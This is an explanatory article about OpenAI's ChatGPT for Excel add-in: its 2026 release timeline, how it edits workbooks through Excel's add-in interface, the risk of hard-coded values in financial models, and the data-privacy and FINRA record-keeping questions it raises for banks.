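# ChatGPT for Excel: OpenAI's March 2026 spreadsheet add-in and its use in finance

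## What OpenAI released on 5 March 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Excel as a public beta on 5 March 2026 and pitched it first to people who work in finance. The add-in opens ChatGPT in a panel beside the spreadsheet in Microsoft Excel. Users type requests in ordinary language, and ChatGPT can read the open file, answer questions about it, and write or change cells. The add-in left beta two months later. It competes with Copilot, the assistant Microsoft builds into Excel.

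On Thursday 5 March, OpenAI released a new AI model, GPT-5.4, and the Excel beta, which ran on it. It also connected ChatGPT to companies that sell financial data, including Moody's. The launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), presents the Excel panel and the data connections as a package for finance teams, but OpenAI did not bring the connections into the panel until 22 April. Before then, they worked only in ChatGPT itself, in a browser or an app, so an analyst who had ChatGPT fetch a company's figures still had to transfer them to the spreadsheet.

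### What an analyst does in a spreadsheet

An Excel file, called a workbook, holds one or more sheets. Each sheet is a grid of cells, and each cell holds either a value or a formula. A small company's workbook might have one sheet for past accounts, one for assumptions and one for the forecast. A formula calculates a value from other cells. If B2 holds this year's sales and B3 the expected growth rate, then =B2*(1+B3) gives next year's sales, and Excel recalculates the result as soon as either number changes.

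That last property is the main reason people in finance are so attached to spreadsheets. Bankers, investors and company treasurers work with forecasts, which depend on assumptions that someone will always want to change, such as whether interest rates stay high or a new factory opens a year late. When an assumption changes, a spreadsheet redoes the arithmetic at once. It also lets people inspect every step, and the client or auditor who receives the file very likely has the same program.

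A financial model is a workbook that computes a company's or project's future finances from stated assumptions. A bakery chain that wants to open ten shops might model the rent, wages and sales of each one over five years. Junior analysts at investment banks spend much of their time on such models. They copy several years of results from a company's published accounts, choose assumptions, write the formulas, check that the totals agree and format the sheets in the bank's house style. When the company reports new results, they repeat part of this work. OpenAI says it wants to take over "writing formulas, tracing links, and fixing models", and that such finance tasks often take hours or days.

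The standard form is the three-statement model, which links a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement so that a change in one carries through to the others. Suppose the bakery buys a van for $50,000 in cash and spreads the cost over five years (and ignore tax). In the first year:

- profit on the income statement falls by $10,000, one year's share of the cost;
- the cash flow statement shows $50,000 going out, because the whole price left the bank account;
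- on the balance sheet, cash drops by $50,000 and a van worth $40,000 appears, so the company's assets fall by $10,000, which matches the fall in profit.

If the two sides of the balance sheet disagree, there is a mistake somewhere in the workbook, and finding it can take an evening.

Analysts often build a discounted cash flow valuation on top. This method puts a value on a business today by adding up the cash it should produce in future, with later cash counting for less. With yearly cash flows C₁ to Cₙ and a discount rate r, the calculation is:

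Value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + T/(1 + r)ⁿ

T, the terminal value, is the value of all the years after the forecast ends. A common formula for it is T = Cₙ(1 + g)/(r − g), where g is the growth rate the analyst expects after that. Suppose a company should produce $10 million, $11 million and $12 million over three years, with a discount rate of 10% and later growth of 2%. The three forecast years are worth about $27 million today. The terminal value is $153 million, or about $115 million in today's money. The company is therefore worth about $142 million, about four-fifths of which comes from the years after the detailed forecast.

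This is why analysts use scenario analysis, which means recalculating a model under different assumptions. In a downside case where every cash flow is a fifth lower, the same company is worth about $114 million. If the discount rate is 9% instead of 10%, it is worth about $163 million.

The workbook gets these answers right only if its formulas are intact. Suppose someone typed 153 into the terminal value cell instead of the formula. Finance people call this a hard-coded value, a number that replaces a formula and does not change when the assumptions do. Nobody would notice at a 10% discount rate, but at 9% the workbook would give about $146 million, which is $17 million too low, without showing an error message. A spreadsheet built by a person or an AI model can look finished and still contain this error.

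ChatGPT for Excel is an agent that reaches the workbook through an add-in. An add-in is a small program that works inside a larger one. Reference managers, for example, use one to put a citation button in Word. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as commands that edit cells. A chatbot that only suggests a formula for the user to paste in is not an agent. If a user asks for a downside case, an agent might read the assumptions sheet, make a copy, lower the growth rates, check the new results and fix a formula that returned an error.

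### The model behind the beta

GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model. In ChatGPT it was called GPT-5.4 Thinking, because it works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI gave it the programming ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and improved its use of tools, which an agent needs to work in a workbook. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had put "a particular focus" on creating and editing spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and it reported that GPT-5.4 scored higher than its previous model on an in-house test of junior bankers' work.

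A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every label, number and formula that the model reads from a workbook counts toward this limit. OpenAI advertised a window of up to one million tokens for GPT-5.4, but only in Codex, its programming agent, and the API, the service through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. In Codex, OpenAI called the large window experimental and counted requests beyond the standard 272,000 tokens double against a user's allowance. It left the context windows in ChatGPT unchanged from the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI gave no separate figure for the Excel panel, so it is safer to assume that ChatGPT's limits apply there.

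The Excel launch post is slightly at odds with this, since OpenAI wrote there that ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 could "handle longer context and more complex tasks". An entry of the same date in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) probably explains the difference. It credits the model with managing its context window better, which would mean making better use of the same space. A million-token window might not have helped much with a giant workbook anyway. On a test that requires the model to follow links through a long list of connections, somewhat like tracing formulas across sheets, OpenAI reported 93.0% for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.4% for inputs between 256,000 and a million.

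### From beta to general release

The product changed quickly after March. All dates are in 2026.

- 5 March: OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 and opens the Excel beta.
- 22 April: OpenAI opens a beta for Google Sheets, Google's spreadsheet program, and adds connectors and skills to both versions. A connector is a link that lets ChatGPT draw on an outside data source (OpenAI calls these "apps"). A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, such as laying out every model in a firm's house format.
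- 5 May: Excel and Sheets leave beta. OpenAI opens them to all ChatGPT plans, the free one included, and moves them from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.
- About 21 May: OpenAI brings ChatGPT to PowerPoint, Microsoft's presentation program, as a beta. Quartz (2026) and the technology site Thurrott both reported that free and paying users could have it.
- 6 July: the PowerPoint version goes on general release.
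- 9 July: OpenAI launches a new desktop app that puts Codex alongside ordinary chat. Codex can now work on an open Excel workbook through the add-in. OpenAI gives no start date for this feature, but its instructions assume the new app.
- 10 September: OpenAI starts a separate product for banks and investors, which it describes in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*.
- 17 September: ChatGPT arrives in Word. One Microsoft add-in now covers Excel, PowerPoint and Word.

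In a launch-day report, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, Nolan (2026) wrongly included Google Sheets in the March beta. OpenAI's date for Sheets is 22 April.

### Who could use it, and where

Sources disagree about where and on which plans the beta was available. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.4 model powers ChatGPT for Excel with finance-optimized reasoning* reports that it was at first limited to the United States, Canada and Australia, and to four paid plans: Plus and Pro for individuals, and Business and Enterprise for organisations. eWeek's *ChatGPT Comes to Excel as OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.4-Powered Spreadsheet Tools* (2026), published the day after the launch, lists the same three countries but adds Edu, the plan for universities. OpenAI's launch post, dated 5 March, currently lists the beta as available worldwide on the business and education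 plans, and everywhere outside the EU on Plus and Pro.

The two accounts may describe different weeks. OpenAI has edited the post, and notices at the top record changes on 22 April and 5 May. The paragraph on availability is undated, but it still calls the Excel version a beta and lists Google Sheets as "coming soon", so it most likely describes the weeks before 22 April, after OpenAI had opened the beta to more countries. The news reports are better evidence for launch day, and a reader who relied on the post alone would overestimate how many people could try the add-in in early March.

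The restrictions by country and plan ended on 5 May. OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, describes the product as available globally and lists every plan from Free to Enterprise, plus those for universities and schools. Usage limits still depend on the plan. Users on Free and Go, the cheapest paid plan, get limited use. For Plus and Pro subscribers, the product shares an allowance with Codex, and large workbooks or long chains of edits use it up faster.

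Organisations first had a free preview. OpenAI set it to end on 2 June, after which use of the add-in counts against a customer's credits, according to its release notes for the Business plan, *ChatGPT Business* (2026). On 6 July, OpenAI again changed how it charges large firms and universities. According to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), a spreadsheet task no longer costs them a fixed number of credits. The price now depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes, so a question about one small table costs less than rebuilding a thirty-sheet workbook.

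### The model in use by December 2026

The last model that OpenAI has publicly tied to the Excel panel is GPT-5.5, in May. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but its release notes up to 30 October list these only for ordinary chat, Codex and Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks, and do not mention the Excel panel. The add-in's page in Microsoft's online store, *ChatGPT*, which OpenAI updated on 15 September, does not name a model.

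By December, the add-in had probably moved to a model newer than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. For the Word version, which comes in the same add-in, OpenAI bills large customers at the rates "for the model you use", which suggests that the model can vary. OpenAI also generally withdraws a model from ChatGPT about 90 days after its successor appears, and GPT-5.6 was in ChatGPT by early August. If the add-in follows the same schedule, GPT-5.5 would have been due for withdrawal by early November. Either way, tests and reviews from March or April concern GPT-5.4, which the add-in stopped using in May.

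It is clearer which model is in use when people work on a spreadsheet from Codex, because they choose the model there. By the end of October, the options included GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Codex can change formulas, formatting and charts in the open workbook, run code, and use other files the user supplies. OpenAI offers this only for Excel, not Google Sheets, and notes that Codex may not take direct control of Excel for every spreadsheet request.

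## How the add-in works and which spreadsheet tasks it performs

ChatGPT for Excel leaves most of the arithmetic to Excel. The model reads the workbook, determines what to change and writes formulas into cells, and Excel calculates the results. The accuracy of those results therefore depends mainly on whether the formulas are right and in the right cells, both of which a user can check.

### One request from start to finish

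In a hypothetical workbook, a single sheet holds this year's revenue (100), the expected growth (5%) and the profit margin (20%), along with two formulas that use these to calculate next year's revenue and profit. An analyst opens the ChatGPT panel and asks for a downside case with 2% growth and an 18% margin.

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT processes the prompt, any attachments and "relevant spreadsheet context". In a small sheet, that could be every cell. In a thirty-sheet workbook, the add-in may have to leave things out, and OpenAI does not explain how it chooses. Users can point ChatGPT to a particular sheet by typing @ and the sheet's name. They can also attach files, such as a PDF of a company's accounts, or ask ChatGPT to look up figures on the web. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so any workbook data or attachments it reads leave the user's computer.

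The model needs the formulas as well as the displayed numbers, because a cell that shows 105 for next year's revenue could contain either a formula or a typed number.

Next the model plans the edit. Here the plan might be to add a column beside the base case, enter the two new assumptions and write formulas that refer to the new column. For big edits, OpenAI recommends asking to see the plan first, with a prompt such as "Before editing, outline exactly which tabs/ranges you'll modify." This seems like good advice, since a wrong range is easier to spot in a one-line plan than in a finished workbook.

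ChatGPT then asks for permission to make the change, as OpenAI described it in the launch post. If the analyst agrees, the add-in writes column C:

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Base case | Downside case |
| 2 | Revenue this year | 100 | =B2 |
| 3 | Growth | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | Profit margin | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | Revenue next year | =B2*(1+B3) | =C2*(1+C3) |
| 6 | Profit next year | =B5*B4 | =C5*C4 |

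Excel fills in the results:

- base case: 100 × 1.05 × 0.20 = 21.0
- downside case: 100 × 1.02 × 0.18 = 18.36

Finally, ChatGPT reports in the panel that profit falls from 21.0 to 18.36 and links the answer to the cells it used. The analyst can follow the link to C6, see the formula =C5*C4, and work back to the assumptions. On a longer task, the model may repeat this loop several times before it answers.

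The permission step is only as useful as the information the user has when approving a change, and OpenAI does not say how much detail the request contains. A user who agrees to "add a downside case in column C" still doesn't know whether C5 will hold a formula or a typed number. It is also unclear whether the step still works as it did in March, because OpenAI mentions it neither on the current help page nor in the September store listing. In that listing, OpenAI tells users to watch changes closely because ChatGPT can edit or delete content by mistake, especially if a request is unclear. On the help page, OpenAI also recommends duplicating an important file before starting.

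### How the commands reach Excel

OpenAI does not describe how the model's changes reach the cells, but Microsoft documents the process for add-ins in general. Microsoft's *Application-specific API model* describes an add-in as a website that Excel displays inside its own window. The website and Excel run as separate programs, so to change a cell, the add-in must send commands through Excel's programming interface, the set of instructions that Excel accepts from other software.

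To do this, the add-in works with stand-ins for parts of the workbook, which Microsoft calls proxy objects. A proxy object might represent the cells C1 to C6. When the add-in sets a value or a colour on it, nothing happens in the workbook yet. The command joins a queue, and Excel runs the whole queue only when the add-in calls a function named sync(). A programmer could write the entire downside column from the example like this:

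```
let cells = sheet.getRange("C1:C6");
cells.values = [["Downside case"], ["=B2"], [0.02], [0.18],
                ["=C2*(1+C3)"], ["=C5*C4"]];
await context.sync();
```

The first line creates the stand-in, the next instruction queues six cell contents, and the last line sends them to Excel together. (OpenAI hasn't said exactly which commands its add-in sends.)

Reading takes a similar exchange. The add-in must request particular properties, such as the values in a range, and then call sync() before it can use them. An agent may need many of these exchanges because it often has to see one result before it can choose the next step. If the model traces an error back through eight cells and reads them one at a time, it needs eight exchanges with Excel and has to process each reply. Loading the whole sheet would take one exchange, but most of the data would be irrelevant and would use up space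 in the context window.

Microsoft warns that sync() can be slow, "especially for Excel on the web", and tells developers to call it as rarely as possible. The web version is probably slower because it depends on Microsoft's servers, so a command may have to travel over the internet and back. In the desktop program, the add-in and Excel exchange data on the same computer. If each exchange took half a second, filling 600 cells one by one would take five minutes, while filling them as one block would take half a second plus whatever time Excel needed for the larger write.

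Excel on the web also limits each request or response to 5 megabytes, according to Microsoft's *Performance optimization using the Excel JavaScript API*. On every platform, an add-in can read at most five million cells from one range. On the web, it will nearly always reach the 5-megabyte limit first, since five million cells would leave only about one byte for each. Microsoft advises collecting values in a list and writing them to a range together. In one of its examples, a program that sets about 10,000 rows individually would probably exceed the web limit, because the commands take up space as well as the values.

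For large edits, developers can also tell Excel to pause calculation until the next sync(). Microsoft demonstrates this with three cells that hold 1, 2 and their sum, 3. The program pauses calculation and changes the inputs to 10 and 20. When it reads the cells back, the sum is still 3, and it changes to 30 only after another sync(). OpenAI doesn't say whether its add-in ever pauses calculation. An add-in that paused calculation and read the result too early would report the old total as the new one, even if the formula was correct.

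Users may not always be able to undo the add-in's edits, although OpenAI's launch post said they could "undo edits if needed". Microsoft describes undo support for add-ins as incomplete. If an add-in uses a command that does not support undo, Excel clears its undo history, and the user can no longer reverse that command or anything before it, including their own work. Microsoft therefore advises developers not to build add-ins that rely on undo. Unless OpenAI has avoided every command that does not support undo, keeping a copy of the original file is safer than relying on Ctrl+Z.

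### What the documented tasks ask of the model

OpenAI advertises the add-in for uses ranging from household budgets to company forecasts. Most of the work is explaining, repairing, updating, cleaning and building workbooks, or running scenarios in them.

Explaining an unfamiliar workbook is the safest of these tasks, because the model doesn't have to change anything. An analyst who takes over a colleague's forecast needs to know which sheets hold the assumptions, which results depend on them and where the figures came from. To explain this, the model has to read widely and tell important inputs from leftover ones. OpenAI's training handout, *ChatGPT for Excel*, has users practise on a headcount plan for a fictional company. In the first prompt, they ask ChatGPT to inspect and summarise every sheet, identify which sheets other figures should rely on and name the plan's main drivers, with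 the instruction "Do not edit the workbook yet." Users can check the summaries against the workbook's tabs to see if ChatGPT skipped a sheet.

To trace an error, the model has to follow formulas backwards. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the user asks why cell B145 shows an error and requests an explanation of the "formula chain". B145 might divide profit by revenue and show #DIV/0!, Excel's message for division by zero. The revenue cell might be zero because it adds up a column on another sheet, and that column might be empty because someone moved the data. The fault is then two steps away from the cell with the message. A poor fix would wrap the formula in IFERROR, an Excel function that can replace an error with a zero, which would hide the message without restoring the missing revenue. Users therefore have reason to read the explanation before accepting the fix.

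When a user asks ChatGPT to enter new assumptions, it must find the right input cells and leave everything else unchanged. OpenAI suggests that users name the sheet, forbid other changes and ask for a summary afterwards. Excel stores 5% as 0.05, so if ChatGPT writes 5 into a cell formatted as a percentage, the value becomes 500%. ChatGPT also needs to recognise when a cell that looks like an input contains a formula, because overwriting the formula would remove its link to the cells it draws on.

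Cleaning data takes judgement. OpenAI's examples include making labels consistent and removing duplicates. "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" are probably the same customer, but two payments of $400 on the same day may be one payment entered twice or two real payments, and the workbook may not show which. The handout includes a sensible prompt for such cases, which asks ChatGPT to audit five sheets for problems that could distort the headcount or budget, rank the problems by business impact and show the records that "need human review". A follow-up prompt asks ChatGPT to add a status column and mark the affected cells in red, so the user can decide each case without searching for rows that ChatGPT deleted.

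Building a model from scratch is the most demanding task for ChatGPT because it has to choose a layout, separate assumptions from calculations, write formulas that still work when copied across columns, and keep units and signs consistent. A monthly budget with categories, totals and charts, another of OpenAI's examples, leaves a fair amount of room for error, but in a three-statement model a single wrong sign can stop the balance sheet from balancing. OpenAI says the add-in can create such workbooks while preserving "structure, formulas, and assumptions", but only testing can show how often the results are correct.

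A scenario changes some assumptions and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. If the base case includes tax and the downside case leaves it out by accident, the two results can't be meaningfully compared. OpenAI's help page suggests a proper scenario request, asking for a new sheet that compares base, upside and downside cases. The handout's step on scenario analysis instead has users ask which departments are most at risk of missing their goals and what trade-offs ChatGPT recommends. That might be useful to a manager, but ChatGPT could answer it from the existing plan without recalculating anything. Someone who wants to know the effect of a three-month hiring delay should specify that delay in the request.

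### When a typed number replaces a formula

Scenarios are also where hard-coded values do the most damage. Suppose that in the example ChatGPT had typed 102 into C5 instead of writing =C2*(1+C3). The sheet would look exactly the same, with revenue of 102 and profit of 18.36, and ChatGPT's answer in the panel would be correct. The trouble starts when the analyst changes the downside case:

| Change to the downside case | Profit with the formula | Profit with 102 typed in |
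|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.36 | 18.36 |
| Growth falls to −4% | 17.28 | 18.36 |
| Margin falls to 15% | 15.30 | 15.30 |
| Both | 14.40 | 15.30 |

With growth of −4%, revenue should fall to 96, but the typed 102 does not change, so profit comes out about 6% too high. The mistake is easy to miss because C6 still multiplies by the margin in C4. An analyst who tests the sheet by changing the margin will see profit change and may conclude that all the cells are linked.

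The problem can be even harder to spot in a longer forecast. Suppose a five-year downside case has 102 typed in for the first year and correct formulas in the other four. If growth changes to −4%, the later years update, but they start from the wrong number, so revenue in year five is 86.6 instead of 81.5.

The model can also type the growth rate directly into a formula, such as =C2*1.02. A quick check for cells without formulas would not find this error. The result updates when this year's revenue changes, but not when the growth rate in C3 does.

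Typing a number into a cell is a mistake only when the workbook should calculate it. Someone has to enter inputs such as the 100 in B2, the growth rates and the margins, and these belong in clearly labelled cells where people expect to change them.

An AI model may type 102 instead of a formula because it can work out the number while planning its answer. The user asked for a downside profit, and a typed 102 gives the requested figure until an assumption changes. Asking for formulas linked to the assumption cells makes the request less ambiguous. Afterwards, the user can change each assumption in turn and check that every result that depends on it changes. Excel can also display formulas in place of results across a whole sheet, which makes a lone 102 in a row of formulas easy to spot.

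### What it could not do at launch, and what has changed

In March, OpenAI said that some of the beta's responses were slow, that generated sheets sometimes needed formatting or layout fixes, and that complex or unusual formulas could need manual work.

OpenAI's current help page and the September store listing don't mention any of the three as a specific limitation of the Excel version, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI has fixed them. The company has not announced fixes, and it still warns users that "Outputs may be incomplete or incorrect" and tells them to check formulas and changed cells. Some improvement is likely, because OpenAI has changed the model at least once since then and added a built-in skill for finance formatting. However, OpenAI has not quantified any improvement in what it has published about these limits.

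Since April, users have been able to run skills and connect outside data sources inside the panel. But skills a user has set up in ChatGPT do not automatically carry over to the add-in.

The panel still can't access ChatGPT's memory, the feature that stores facts and preferences between conversations. An analyst who has told ChatGPT on the web to show all figures in thousands must repeat the instruction in Excel or save it in a skill. Conversations don't carry over either, so an analyst who has discussed growth rates with ChatGPT in a browser must put the conclusions into a prompt or an attachment. OpenAI listed both restrictions on its help page and repeated them in September, six months after the launch.

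It is harder to say which advanced Excel features work. In a guide published two days after the general release, Dogra (2026), in *ChatGPT is Now Inside Excel and Google Sheets*, gave a long list of unsupported features. The main ones were:

- VBA automation, which covers macros, the small programs people store in a workbook to repeat a task;
- Office Scripts, a newer way to automate the same sort of work;
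- Power Query, which imports data from other sources and reshapes it;
- pivot tables and the Data Model, which summarise large tables and link them together;
- data validation, which restricts what people can enter in a cell;
- slicers and timelines, the clickable filters on many dashboards;
- advanced charts.

OpenAI's help page now says only that features "such as VBA and macros may not be fully supported". OpenAI may have added some of the other features since May, or it may just have shortened the list.

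Some evidence suggests the longer list was too strict even in May. OpenAI's handout, from 30 April, includes a request for ChatGPT to add a drop-down column for the status of each record. Excel drop-down lists are normally made with data validation, which Dogra lists as unsupported. Perhaps ChatGPT could create a simple list but not more complicated rules. The only safe way to check the other listed features is to try them on a copy of the workbook. Macros need the most caution because OpenAI still names them as a weak point, and older company workbooks may rely heavily on them.

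OpenAI says the add-in handles "large, multi-tab files" but gives no maximum number of cells or sheets. Dogra reported that very large workbooks could produce partial results because the model can take in only so much at once. This is a particular problem in summaries, where no error message appears if a sheet is left out. In May, users could attach up to 20 files to a message, each up to 25 megabytes.

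### Working on the workbook from Codex

Since the summer, users have also been able to give instructions from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in the ChatGPT desktop app. Codex accesses the open workbook through the add-in, so the user still has to install the add-in, sign in and open the workbook in Excel. The user then selects Codex in the desktop app and either types @Microsoft Excel or asks it to work on the open workbook. If OpenAI's Computer Use feature, which lets the model operate programs on the screen, is available, Codex can open Excel and start the add-in itself.

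The side panel suits questions about the open sheet, while Codex makes more sense when the job also involves other files or needs a program. For example, a retailer might have sales files from 40 branches, all in slightly different layouts. An analyst using the panel would have to attach them in at least two batches because of the limit Dogra reported. Codex could write a short program that reads all the files the analyst has supplied, corrects the column names, adds up the sales and puts the totals in the open workbook.

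If Codex calculates a total in its own program and writes only the answer into Excel, the total becomes another typed number that nobody can trace from the workbook. That may be fine for a one-off import, but for a forecast that the company will update every month, it would be better to have Codex put the cleaned data on a separate sheet and let Excel formulas add it up. OpenAI leaves the choice to the user and the model, and tells users in its Codex instructions to review the changes before they save or share the workbook.

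OpenAI's Work agent can create or edit spreadsheet files, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*, but users who want ChatGPT to inspect and change an open workbook directly from the desktop app need Codex and the add-in. An analyst could ask Work for a new budget file. The side panel is simpler than Work or the desktop app with Codex for changing two growth rates in a model that is already open.

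## Who can see the workbook and what firms can control

The add-in sends parts of the workbook to OpenAI whether an analyst uses the side panel or Codex, and Microsoft may be able to read those parts too. A business plan limits what OpenAI may do with the data and gives the employer more control, but the data still leaves the firm. This matters especially to banks, because a workbook might name a company that a client secretly plans to buy.

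### Where the contents go

OpenAI receives the selected cells, the prompt, any attachments and whatever a connector fetches from the firm's other systems. According to OpenAI's help page, the product stores the user's data "locally", and the user can delete or download it in the settings. "Locally" presumably means on the user's own computer, but OpenAI doesn't define it. OpenAI also says it may keep some logs for 30 days for "safety and integrity purposes", but not whether they include the contents of cells. A firm should probably assume they can, because logs without the text would be of limited use for investigating misuse.

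Microsoft is involved because the add-in runs inside Excel and comes from Microsoft's store. OpenAI warns that, under the store's terms, Microsoft "may have the ability to read the content of your Excel workbook", along with attachments and prompts. In the September store listing, OpenAI says that Microsoft and OpenAI may receive chats, attachments and workbook content so that the add-in can read and update files. Neither statement shows that anyone at Microsoft looks at the data. A firm that keeps its workbooks in Microsoft's cloud already trusts Microsoft with their contents, but the add-in may also give Microsoft prompts and attachments, such as a PDF contract that was never in Excel. The firm's own agreement with Microsoft governs its use of Excel, so its lawyers need to read that agreement as well as OpenAI's terms.

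### Training, transfer and retention

Even if OpenAI promised never to train a model on a workbook, it could still receive a copy and keep it for years. Firms therefore need to ask separately whether OpenAI trains on their data, whether the data leaves the firm, and how long OpenAI keeps it.

The usual worry about training future models on users' text is that a later model might repeat something confidential to a stranger. OpenAI does not train on inputs or outputs from its business and education plans unless the customer opts in, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. On personal plans, the add-in follows the training preference in the user's ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* explains that users can turn training off, which suggests that it is on by default. A freelance accountant who has never opened that setting may be supplying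 clients' figures as training material.

The data leaves the firm on every plan. OpenAI encrypts business data in transit and in storage, which protects it from outsiders, but its systems have to handle the text in readable form while the model works on it, for example to explain a formula.

OpenAI gives more detail about how long it keeps chats in ordinary ChatGPT than in the Excel panel. Business and Enterprise accounts keep chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), though the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a fixed period of 90 days or more. OpenAI says in its macOS instructions that it schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's account or needs them for security or legal reasons.

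| | Personal plans | Business | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI train on the data? | Depends on the user's setting | Not by default | Not by default |
| Does the data leave the firm? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but eligible customers can choose the storage region |
| How long does OpenAI keep ordinary chats? | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them, or for a period the owner sets |
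| How long does OpenAI keep add-in logs? | Up to 30 days for some | Up to 30 days for some | Up to 30 days for some |

OpenAI keeps the add-in's spreadsheet conversations separate from the main chat history, so the retention rules for ordinary chats may not apply to them in the same way. An Enterprise owner who sets a 90-day limit would need to ask OpenAI whether it covers spreadsheet conversations. OpenAI also offers some customers "zero data retention", but it describes that option for the API, so a bank can't assume it covers the add-in.

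### Who may use the add-in

At launch, OpenAI left the add-in off by default in Enterprise, Edu and Teacher workspaces. Administrators can turn it on for specific people through custom roles and groups. A bank might allow it for its branch budgeting team but not for the team working on a confidential takeover. The launch post does not list Business workspaces among those where the add-in is off by default, so smaller firms on that plan may want to check the setting.

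A bank's brokerage arm needs this control because it must supervise the tools its staff use. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms, and its Rule 3110 requires each to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. FINRA has no separate rulebook for AI, and *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, tells firms that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It also says firms should work out how to comply before they test or deploy a generative AI tool. If the add-in is off by default, compliance staff have time to do this before anyone pastes in a client's accounts.

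The workspace switch controls the Excel and Google Sheets versions together, so a firm can't use it to allow one and block the other. It also may not block personal accounts, since OpenAI doesn't say that it does. An employee who can install the add-in from Microsoft's store might then sign in with a personal account, even a free one, and the personal terms would apply to the firm's workbook.

A firm can deal with personal accounts more directly through Microsoft 365. It can block the public store and still have its Microsoft administrator deploy the add-in to chosen users or groups. A careful bank would manage access in both places.

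Administrators can also decide which connectors employees may use, for instance by allowing a market data service but blocking the client database. Firms can build their own connectors with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI models to other software. OpenAI asks developers to label the tools in these connectors accurately as read-only and non-destructive, and tools without labels may not appear in the panel. This reduces the chance that a request about a spreadsheet alters a record in another system.

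### Encryption keys and storage regions

Enterprise Key Management lets a customer, such as a bank, control the keys that encrypt its stored data. If the bank ends its contract or suspects a break-in, it can withdraw a key, and OpenAI should no longer be able to open the data that key protected. The bank therefore doesn't have to rely on OpenAI to delete everything promptly. But while the service is running, OpenAI's systems can read the data, and the key would not normally protect a copy on an analyst's laptop or at Microsoft.

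Data residency means that a customer chooses the country or region where OpenAI stores its content. Banks may need this because some countries restrict where firms can hold customer data, and some clients write similar limits into their contracts. OpenAI offers eligible Enterprise customers storage in ten places, including Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. For running the model, the only locations it offers as a choice are the United States and Europe. A bank in Singapore could therefore store its data at home while the model processes the workbook in another country. That might satisfy a rule about storage but would break a rule against processing data abroad.

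OpenAI promises to store and process data from the add-in in a chosen region only "where available", and it doesn't list where that is. A bank that depends on this should get written confirmation of the region for the add-in.

### Records of prompts and answers

A firm's own software can collect the add-in's prompts and responses through OpenAI's Compliance API. Enterprise customers can also connect ChatGPT to common programs that detect confidential data leaving the firm or gather security logs in one place.

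Brokers have a legal reason to collect these records. According to FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires them to keep the business communications they send and receive, along with any approvals of them. They must keep these for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. They must keep some other records for at least six years, according to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations.

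It is less clear whether a conversation with a spreadsheet assistant counts as a communication. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI*, argues that AI output may count as correspondence or as a communication to retail or institutional clients, depending on who receives it. On that reading, a paragraph about a downside case might not count while it stays in the analyst's panel, but would if the analyst pasted it into an email to a client. Firms can't know in advance which paragraphs analysts will send, so the simplest policy is to keep them all.

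The rule may also change. It covers communications that relate to a broker's "business as such", and the SEC planned to issue a proposal in October 2026 to clarify or drop that phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). A proposal alone would not change which records brokers have to keep.

OpenAI may keep its safety logs for up to about a month, well short of three years, so they can't replace the firm's own archive. The copy in the add-in can't either, because the user can delete it. OpenAI does not say on its help page how long prompts stay available through the Compliance API, or whether they disappear when a user deletes the local copy. A broker should therefore export the prompts regularly, perhaps every night, to storage that employees can't edit.

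FINRA also says firms "may want to consider" keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and having people check the results. Firms could find it hard to establish the model version for the Excel panel, since OpenAI has not publicly named the model there since May. If a client disputes a valuation in 2028, the bank might have the prompt and the answer but not know which model generated it.

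OpenAI says the Compliance API provides prompts and responses, but does not say whether it also lists every cell that ChatGPT read or changed. If ChatGPT answers "I updated the growth assumptions" but also overwrote a formula, the log may not show the overwrite. Firms could find it by comparing copies of the workbook saved before and after a large edit.

FINRA has since turned to its priorities for 2027. It wants brokerage firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

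### Whether model risk guidance applies

Bank regulators call a quantitative method, such as one that predicts how many borrowers will default, a "model". Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. In April 2026, three banking agencies replaced the main US guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

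The new guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also left out simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets.

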